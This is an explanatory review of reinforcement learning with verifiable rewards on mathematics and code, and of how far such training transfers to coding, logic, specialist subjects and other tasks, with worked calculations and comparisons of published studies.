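# Transfer of mathematics and coding reinforcement learning to agentic, cyber and scientific skills

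## What is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and what counts as transfer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most published work uses mathematics and programming problems. Developers hope this training will also improve other skills, such as scientific reasoning and operating software tools, but they worry that it could also improve skill at breaking into computer systems. Transfer is a change in performance on kinds of task that the training left out.

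### Pretraining, imitation and reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its reasoning system R1 on DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, and a substantial part of that text was mathematics and code.

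Many training recipes next use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and trains the model to imitate the answers token by token. This works well when the examples are good. But written solutions tend to omit false starts and checking, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitating them can keep a model from exploring better ways to reason.

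RLVR does not use the example answers. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots mostly relied on a second model, trained on human preferences, to score each answer. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a plain function that gives a fixed positive reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. The RLVR training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions whose constraints a program could verify.

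In studies of RLVR, "base model" means the model before the training under study. That model may already have been through SFT, or even earlier reinforcement learning.

### One step of training

The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step runs like this:

1. The current model answers the same problem several times. Random choice among likely tokens makes the attempts differ. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped SFT, each step took 32 questions with 16 attempts at each.
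2. A program checks every attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

4. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less so.

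Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The squared differences from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.43. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. The four advantages sum to zero before rounding.

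Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is crude. If a solution contains nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. If a lucky guess gives the right answer, training makes the whole attempt more likely. The full GRPO formula also caps how much credit a token can earn as its probability changes within one step, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

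*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. If *k* of *G* attempts are correct, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) ÷ *G*. One success in four gives 0.43, and two in four give 0.5, the maximum. Zero or four successes in four give zero, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves.

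Silent groups, in which all *G* attempts succeed or all fail, are common. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of a silent group is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, or about two in three at a 5% success rate and eight attempts. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on six kinds of problem. They had to start from the instruction-tuned version because the pretrained one produced no correct attempts in several of the six. RLVR thus builds on successes the model can already reach by chance, which is one reason people dispute whether it teaches new abilities or only makes a model use old ones reliably (elicitation).

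The other distinctive feature of the loop is that the model learns from attempts it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy learning. SFT is off-policy because its examples come from elsewhere and stay the same as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* compares one model trained on correct answers sampled once from the starting model with another trained on correct answers sampled afresh from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, when the fresh samples still resembled the old ones, but later the model with fresh samples did clearly better.

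### Why mathematics and code

Answers to mathematics and coding problems are easy to check. A mathematics problem often ends in a single number or expression, which a program can compare with the known answer. For a coding problem, the trainer runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematics problems are well-posed and have unambiguous solutions, which made them a popular stand-in for reasoning in general.

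Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also benefits from a large supply of problems. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both competition sites, had a model write candidate tests for them, and kept the tests that separated correct submissions from faulty ones. Pretraining also helps, because base models have read so much mathematics and code that they already produce some correct attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* credits that exposure with giving reinforcement learning something to select from.

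Some mathematics and coding tasks are hard or slow to check automatically. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, and it did little reinforcement learning on large software engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long. For writing, it is difficult to construct a dependable rule-based reward. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that even a reliable check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Researchers have since extended RLVR to logic puzzles, questions about tables and multiple-choice science, all of which have some automatic check.

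### What transfer means

Transfer is a change, positive or negative, in a model's performance on a kind of task that was absent from the training under study. The model may still have seen related text in pretraining, which covers almost any subject to some extent. The source domain is the kind of task the model trained on, and the target domain is the kind researchers test it on. If a model trains on competition mathematics and then writes better programs, mathematics is the source and code is the target.

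The boundary between kinds of task is partly a matter of choice. *DeepSeekMath* trained on two mathematics collections and classed every other benchmark as out-of-domain, although those were also mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate whole subjects, so for a model trained on mathematics, only code and knowledge-heavy questions count as new. A claim of transfer between mathematics benchmarks is much weaker than a claim of transfer between subjects.

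The choice of measure also matters. The simplest is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the base model to the trained one. Huan and colleagues use a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on the target benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. An index above zero means positive transfer. Because the index divides by the gain on mathematics, it can be very large for a model that barely improves at mathematics. One of their SFT models scores 741.5 on non-mathematical reasoning largely for this reason, so the raw accuracies are a safer guide.

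The targets of most interest differ in how much they have in common with the usual sources:

| Target | What it shares with mathematics and code | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Other text problems (logic, law, medicine) | A written question, a chain of reasoning, one final answer | Specialist knowledge; in law or finance, judgement about ambiguous documents |
| Agentic tasks, which take many steps and use tools such as a terminal or browser | Planning, writing code, checking intermediate results | Feedback from outside the model, recovery from errors, much longer sequences of actions |
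| Science | Calculation; exam questions with a single right answer | A large body of fact; the design and practical conduct of experiments, which no quick program can mark |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation: finding a security flaw in software and turning it into a working attack | Reading and writing code; often a clear test of success | Detailed knowledge of how systems fail, a search for behaviour the programmer never intended, and usually tool use |

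Hu and colleagues suggest one way to order such targets. They call mathematics and code structured, because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation, and they expect less transfer to unstructured tasks that require interpretation. On this view, security work is close to code. That also makes it harder to say what counts as transfer, because much of what a model needs for an attack is ordinary programming skill, which its developer trained on purpose.

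### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from running a released RLVR model and its base model on the same tests. Hu and colleagues began with 466 candidates from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, confirmed that 31 were trained with reinforcement learning, and selected 18 with public training data to compare with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Such comparisons cover models that people use, but they provide weak evidence about causes because the training recipes differ in algorithm, settings and mixture of data. If a model trained on both mathematics and code improves at logic, researchers can't tell which subject caused the improvement.

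Training on a single domain removes that ambiguity. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, after removing overlap with the test questions. Huan and colleagues held the problems fixed and varied the method, using SFT on one copy of a model and RLVR on another. These experiments can show that the training caused a change, but the same change may not appear in other models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical mathematics data moved two base models in opposite directions on many untrained tasks. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than frontier models, and the one that Hu and colleagues used in their main runs had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it had some reasoning skill before the experiment began.

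A fuller design trains a separate model on each domain and tests every model on all the domains. The results form a matrix with sources as rows and targets as columns, and the diagonal shows how much each model gains on the domain it practised. Yang and colleagues built one from six domains, with 1,000 training questions in each. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy at predicting what a program will do by 14.6 points, against 5.0 for training on mathematics. If mathematics had been the only source tested, the 5.0 would have looked like a benefit specific to mathematics. If every source in a column lifts the target by a similar amount, the likely cause is something general, such as tidier answers, rather than a skill particular to one source. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that some targets, including mathematics,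 code and science, gain more than others from training on other domains.

Using equal numbers of questions from each domain in a matrix does not ensure equal learning, because a model learns little from a domain full of silent groups. Noise is a problem when each cell comes from one training run and many cells differ by only a few points. The domains in these matrices are all self-contained text problems, so the results are not direct evidence about long tool-using tasks or hacking.

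Outsiders cannot run any of these experiments on the most powerful models, which leaves the withheld-training comparison. In this design, a developer states that it left some kind of task out of a model's training, often because the skill is hazardous, and tests the model on that kind of task alongside other models. This is the only one of the four designs that regularly covers frontier models and dangerous skills, but it is also the least controlled. The models differ in size, pretraining data and much else, so a high score cannot be attributed to mathematics or coding practice in particular. Even if a developer leaves exploitation exercises out of reinforcement learning, the model may still learn some of the same things from security writing in its pretraining text and from debugging exercises. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have the skill but fail to show it under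 the test conditions.

### What can look like transfer

Test questions that appeared in the pretraining text are the best-documented source of misleading results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model popular in RLVR research, the first 60% of each problem in the benchmark MATH-500. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. Earlier work had found that rewarding Qwen at random still raised its MATH-500 score, and this seems to be because the training helped it recall answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A leaked target benchmark could mislead a transfer study in the same way, since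 training on a different subject might also help the model recall answers.

Answer format has a subtler effect. A checker that looks for the final answer in a particular place will reject a correct answer written elsewhere. RLVR soon teaches the model to put the answer where the checker looks, and scores then rise on every test with the same checker. DeepSeek rewarded format directly, with the same weight as correctness. Wu and colleagues found that using the official chat template sharply lowered the base Qwen models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought scores back to their level without the template. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Heckel in which the gap between trained and base models largely disappeared after both were adapted to the format and style of the test.

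Better formatting does not explain all the gains from training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500 by type. Correct reasoning in the wrong format made up only 1.8% of the base model's answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training, so in that case most of the gain came from better reasoning. It is best to check the source of the gain each time, ideally by marking answers both strictly and leniently.

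Longer answers also make transfer harder to interpret. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from brief solutions to ones of hundreds or thousands of tokens, with more checking and backtracking. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. A habit of working longer should help on many untrained tasks, and that counts as transfer by the definition above. But the gain would come from using more computation, and would be little evidence that the model knows more about the target task. A fair comparison lets the base model use more computation too. Wu and colleagues do something close to this when they estimate the base model's ceiling by counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

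Undisclosed training data can make transfer impossible to establish, because nobody can call a task untrained without knowing what the training contained. DeepSeek-R1 is known for mathematics and code, but its reinforcement learning data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry, so its strong science results are poor evidence of transfer from mathematics. DeepSeek published that figure, but when a developer publishes only a general statement about what it left out of training, readers have to take the boundary between trained and untrained tasks on trust.

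## Does training on mathematics or code alone improve other kinds of reasoning?

Training on mathematics alone usually makes a language model better at programming problems, and training on code alone often makes it better at mathematics. Gains in logic puzzles, law and medicine are smaller and less reliable, and some models get worse at them. The evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

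In 2025, Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and found improvements almost everywhere, while Hu and colleagues found improvements mostly in mathematics and code. Their results differ less than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from the starting models, the tests and the way each group averaged its scores.

### The two studies

Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RLVR, with 16 attempts per problem and 140 training steps. Other copies learned by SFT on solutions to the same problems from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer. One SFT copy imitated long solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, and another imitated its shorter ones. The researchers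 then ran four tests of mathematics, four of other kinds of reasoning, and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

The RLVR copy improved on all twelve benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, it rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. On ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, it rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The gains were small on HeadQA, which uses exam questions for healthcare specialists (2.6 points), and on the instruction-following test IFEval (0.8 points).

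The copy trained by SFT on long solutions did almost as well on the 2024 AIME, at 52.0%, but it fell to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. The researchers concluded that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks, while SFT reduces performance on them. In the ICLR 2026 version, Huan and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to on-policy learning, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervision.

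Hu and colleagues compared released models with their base models on tests of mathematics, code and "general reasoning", which covered law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. In the 14-model version of the study, accuracy rose by an average of 3.57 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 1.48 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics tests and 5.82 on code tests, and lost 0.27 on general reasoning.

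The average loss of 1.48 points outside the trained domains covers a wide range of results, from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 46.3. The model with the largest gain, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, started from a mathematics specialist that had a lot of room to improve elsewhere. Without it, the average would be a loss of about 5 points. Three of the 14 models were trained on chat, finance or instruction following, so they provide no evidence about mathematics or code. Six of the 14 got worse even in their own domain, which suggests that some of the training recipes were poor or the tests were noisy.

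The controlled experiment, which trained a separate copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each domain, gives cleaner results. The copy trained on mathematics improved at both mathematics and code. The copy trained on code improved at code, but the effect on its mathematics was weaker and less consistent. Both copies got worse at general reasoning.

The claim that training on either mathematics or code improves the other therefore rests mainly on the released models. Those trained only on code gained 15.44 points on mathematics, more than the 9.49 they gained on code. Those trained only on mathematics gained 4.77 points on code and 2.18 on mathematics.

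Hu and colleagues' significance tests for these changes treat the questions as the random sample. A significant result therefore shows that two particular models differ, but not that a second training run would give the same result. Each domain had only one run.

### The transferability index by hand

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with the index introduced earlier, which is the mean relative gain on the other tests divided by the mean relative gain on mathematics, times 100. A test's relative gain is its gain in points divided by its starting score.

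Their table of scores contains everything needed to work out the index for the RLVR copy:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 42.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 27.4 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 5.9 | 21% |
| **Mathematics, mean** | | | **26.2** | **176%** |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 15.1 | 35% |
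| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 10.9 | 37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 511% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 | 7% |
| **Other reasoning, mean** | | | **20.8** | **148%** |

Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of about 84%, but Huan and colleagues report 79.6%. They may have used gains in points instead of relative gains here, since dividing the mean point gains, 20.8 by 26.2, matches their figure within rounding. The difference is small, but the choice of calculation changes a ranking. By the published formula, the SFT copy with long solutions scores about 86%, slightly above the RLVR copy, even though it got worse at both programming and HeadQA. Huan and colleagues report 68.6% for that copy.

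Most of the 84% index comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that a rise of 54.7 points counts as a relative gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the mean relative gain on the other three tests is 26%, and the index falls to about 15%. Low base scores on the two AIME tests similarly inflate the denominator of the index. Removing only the AIME tests raises the index to about 444%, and removing ACPBench as well gives 79%.

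An average of relative gains gives a lot of weight to tests where the model started near zero. Going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, so the average mostly reflects which tests had low starting scores.

The jump on ACPBench is also weak evidence of better planning. The base model scored 10.7%, below the 25% that random guessing would earn on questions with four options. The SFT copy trained on short solutions had the highest ACPBench score, 69.3%, although it had barely improved on the 2024 AIME (from 13.0% to 16.0%). The base model probably often gave answers in a form the checker couldn't read, and all three kinds of training fixed that.

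The 10.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench is better evidence of transfer, because the model had to write working programs and both SFT copies got worse at it.

### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies found that training on mathematics improves programming. Their results differ on subjects that depend on specialist knowledge. Huan and colleagues found a small gain on healthcare questions, while Hu and colleagues found losses on a group of legal, financial and medical tests.

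The two studies average their results differently, which widens the gap between their findings. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions and repetitions, so a few large tests can outweigh many small ones, while Huan and colleagues weight every test equally. In Hu and colleagues' study, the copy of the model trained on mathematics improved on code but still showed a significant loss across all the untrained tests combined.

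The starting models also differed. Huan and colleagues used a raw pretrained model, while Hu and colleagues' controlled runs used a model that had already learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A raw model can improve on almost any test just by giving tidier answers, whatever the subject of the training.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) show the effect of the starting point in *Can One Domain Help Others?*. They applied the same training to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model and the "instruct" version, which had already been through SFT. One test used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns what. The base model scored 0.27% before training, 21.46% after training on competition mathematics, 31.24% after training on code, and 30.69% after training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

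The instruct version started at 31.50% and scored 29.66% after mathematics training and 32.14% after code training. The raw model's large gain therefore only brought it to about the level the instruct version had reached without any RLVR.

On this account, Hu and colleagues found less transfer because their model had already made the easy gains. But earlier imitation does not prevent transfer altogether. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. After RLVR on about 49,000 mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench scores rose by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger. They did not report tests in law, finance or medicine, so their results show transfer only to code.

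They also found a pattern that could explain some of the losses in the other study. They first limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens, which was less than their model was used to. Its mathematics scores dropped while it learned to shorten its reasoning, and recovered only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Hu and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens and trained for 625 steps, one pass through 40,000 problems in batches of 64, so their training may have ended during a similar dip. This is a conjecture, and their models did improve in the domains they were trained on, which a severe dip would have prevented.

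Model size seems to matter less. Among the released models that Huan and colleagues examined, a 1.5-billion-parameter model has a higher transferability index than the related 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, although the index is a poor measure of transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

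### Between mathematics and code

In *Magistral* (2025), a report on its first reasoning models, Mistral trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and another only on code, then tested both copies on both subjects. Before this training, the model scored 32.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, and 22.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

- Mathematics training raised the scores to 62.5% on AIME and 38.3% on LiveCodeBench.
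- Code training raised them to 49.7% on AIME and 42.7% on LiveCodeBench.

Training on mathematics raised the model's code score by 15.6 points, compared with 20.0 from training on code. Training on code raised its mathematics score by 17.5 points, compared with 30.3 from training on mathematics. These are large effects, but they come from one training run of each kind and one test per subject.

Other experiments with mathematics-only training mostly agree that it helps with contest programming. The results on simpler programming tests are mixed:

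| Experiment | Starting model | Programming test | Before (%) | After mathematics only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 24B model | LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.7 | 38.3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, raw | LiveCodeBench v2 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B, after imitating R1 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 44.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 14B, after imitating R1 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.1 | 58.9 |
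| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | HumanEval | 70.1 | 82.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | MBPP | 64.8 | 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | HumanEval | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | MBPP | 62.8 | 53.6 |

Some of the gain on code could come from the mathematics inside programming problems. Chen and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic and found that mathematics training helped on every topic, with larger gains on mathematical ones such as counting and combinatorics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on either mathematics or code improved the other. It attributes the gains mainly to better general reasoning, such as keeping track of earlier steps, rather than to mathematical content.

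A more recent comparison, *Falcon-H1R* (2026), favours mathematics as the single training subject. The mathematics-only run scored 83.1% on the 2025 AIME and 68.6% on LiveCodeBench, while the code-only run scored 79.2% and 70.8%. The mathematics-only run was therefore 3.9 points ahead on mathematics and only 2.2 points behind on code. A third run, trained on science questions, scored lowest on both tests, at 77.7% and 63.7%. These scores do not show how much each run improved over the starting model.

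The main exception is a study by Li and colleagues, who conclude that mathematics training improves puzzle solving but tends to harm coding. Their base model's average coding score fell from 67.46% to 60.60% after training on competition mathematics. But that average combines a gain of nearly 12 points on HumanEval with a loss of more than 25 on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short, fairly easy programming problems, so the model is unlikely to have become much better at one and much worse at the other.

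The format of the prompt is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues trained a model on truth-teller puzzles and then tested its coding on MBPP with three templates, which are the fixed text placed around each question. It scored 3.0% with a blank template, 51.8% with the template used in training and 64.4% with the standard Qwen template, compared with 64.8% before the puzzle training.

They suspect a similar problem in the other direction. Code training lowered the raw model's score on MATH500 from 56.4% to 50.8%, and they found that its answers had become inconsistent in format, which made them hard to extract. The instruct version's score rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. Its AIME score also rose, from 13.33% to 16.67%, but the test has only 30 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer.

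The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on two sets of mathematics problems, one with a normal mix of difficulty and one with mostly hard problems. The hard set gave better results on the 2024 AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but worse results on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%), where accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps of training on hard problems. Results on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding benchmark, were almost the same for both sets. A developer who filters the training set to raise mathematics scores could therefore weaken the model on easy tasks in other subjects.

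Training on one subject after the other seems to avoid much of this interference. Chen and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then on code. The code training raised its LiveCodeBench score by a further 7.4 points and changed its AIME scores by one point or less.

### From fixing software to other tasks

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most real programming. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only on repairing real software. Each problem contained a bug report from the code-sharing site GitHub and the contents of the relevant files. The model proposed an edit, and a program compared it with the edit the project's developers had accepted. The reward was a similarity score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the edit had the wrong format. This check is cruder than running tests, because a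 correct fix that looks different from the accepted one gets a lower reward.

After 1,600 steps, the researchers tested the model on tasks it had not trained on. They also tested an SFT model trained on code-editing examples mixed with general coding and dialogue data.

| Test | Before (%) | After RLVR (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
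| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, instruct) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval-I) | 60.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics, strict marking (MATH) | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics, lenient marking (MATH) | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

The largest programming gains were in predicting what a program does, a skill close to finding a bug. There was no gain in using software libraries, which depends more on knowing particular tools, and almost none in general knowledge.

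The two rows for mathematics use different marking rules. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the requested format, while the lenient rule also accepts one in a box, the usual convention for mathematics. RLVR raised the strict score by 10.5 points and the lenient score by 2.8, so about three-quarters of the gain in the strict score came from better compliance with the format.

The marking rule also changes the result for SFT. The SFT model lost 9.2 points in mathematics under strict marking but gained 0.8 under lenient marking, so its mathematical ability had not declined.

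This raises doubts about some of the damage that Huan and colleagues attribute to SFT. Their SFT copy with long solutions fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of telling factual statements from invented ones. Random answers would score about 50% on a balanced test of that kind, so 2.3% can't be a measure of what the model knows. The model had probably stopped giving short, readable verdicts. That is still a problem for users, but a developer could fix it more easily than a loss of knowledge.

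### Logic, tables and specialist subjects

Cheng and colleagues tested the widest range of subjects. They trained separate copies of base Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems. Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training on almost any domain, while logic, simulation and table scores mostly rose only after training on that same domain.

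Within the same subject, easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval improved readily after training on other domains, while harder ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench improved much less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so any training could bring those skills out. The copy trained on a mix of domains did about as well on each domain as the copy trained only on that domain.

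The scores in this experiment are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested each model every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average over 13 tests. This could hide a collapse later in training, like the one on HumanEval.

The same study compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size and origin trained mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on the 2024 AIME (47.5% against 34.9%), but lower on a test of reading tables (63.3% against 82.0%) and on zebra puzzles (0.54% against 45.21%).

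Open-Reasoner-Zero probably scored so low on the puzzles because it failed to return a grid that the checker could read, so the scores are not strong evidence that mathematics training does not teach logic. The test gave partial credit, and even a poor attempt at filling in the grid should earn more than half a percent. Li and colleagues, using a different set of zebra puzzles, had found that mathematics training lifted a raw model from near zero to 21%.

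*Magistral* reports results for a larger model, Magistral Medium, trained on mathematics and code together. Although the training used only text, the model improved at questions about images. It scored 70% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, up 5%, and gained 12% on a harder version that puts the question itself inside the image. The largest improvements were on scientific questions that need reasoning in words. Its instruction-following score rose only from 86.8% to 87.4%, and its function-calling score from 87.2% to 87.4%, but the model already did well on both tests, so it had limited room to improve.

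The evidence on law, finance and medicine comes mainly from Hu and colleagues, and some of it has the same problem with unreadable answers. Fino1-8B, one of their released models, was trained on finance. Its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. Guessing would score far higher than either figure, so the drop is almost no evidence about medical reasoning. The model's drop from 64.18% to 48.39% on a test of checking statements against tables is more believable because its starting score was well above chance.

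Their third controlled copy makes the general reasoning results harder to interpret. After training on 40,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics and code, it improved significantly at mathematics, held steady on code, and got significantly worse on the general reasoning tests. Hu and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that practice on some legal, financial or medical questions does not help with others, because they share no method. But since training on a broad mix of subjects also lowered these scores, the losses after mathematics or code training may have little to do with the subject. The shared settings, including the short answer limit, could have lowered the scores of all three copies.

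## Why would practice at mathematics improve anything else?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Reinforcement learning might bring out abilities the model had from pretraining, whatever the subject of practice. It might strengthen general habits of reasoning, such as checking an answer. It might change the model less than training by imitation does. Or the parameter changes that help with mathematics might also help with other subjects. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about skills a model barely has.

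### Bringing out what the model already knows

If practice mostly brings out existing ability, practice at something other than mathematics should work about as well. Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pretrained model. One copy practised on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another practised on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies without access to correct answers.

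| Test | Before (%) | After mathematics (%) | After chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, mean of 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The mathematics copy gained 24.4 points on HumanEval although its training set contained almost no programming. The chat copy gained 23.8 points, so most of the improvement in coding can't depend on anything special to mathematics.

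The gains also came quickly. A copy reached 83.5% on HumanEval after training on only 1,000 chat prompts for 15 iterations, too little practice to learn programming from scratch. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9%, well below the 4-billion-parameter model, and reached 87.2% after mathematics training. It probably started low because it often failed to deliver its solutions in a usable form, not because it was a worse programmer.

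One weakness of the experiment, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a good preference model may favour correct and well-reasoned replies, so the chat copy may have received some reward for correctness. The chat prompts also covered many subjects. Mathematics practice kept a small advantage on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%.

### Giving the base model more attempts

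A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it only rarely shows it. Researchers separate the two by allowing many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each one in 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but with 32 attempts per problem, the score falls from 81% to 50%.

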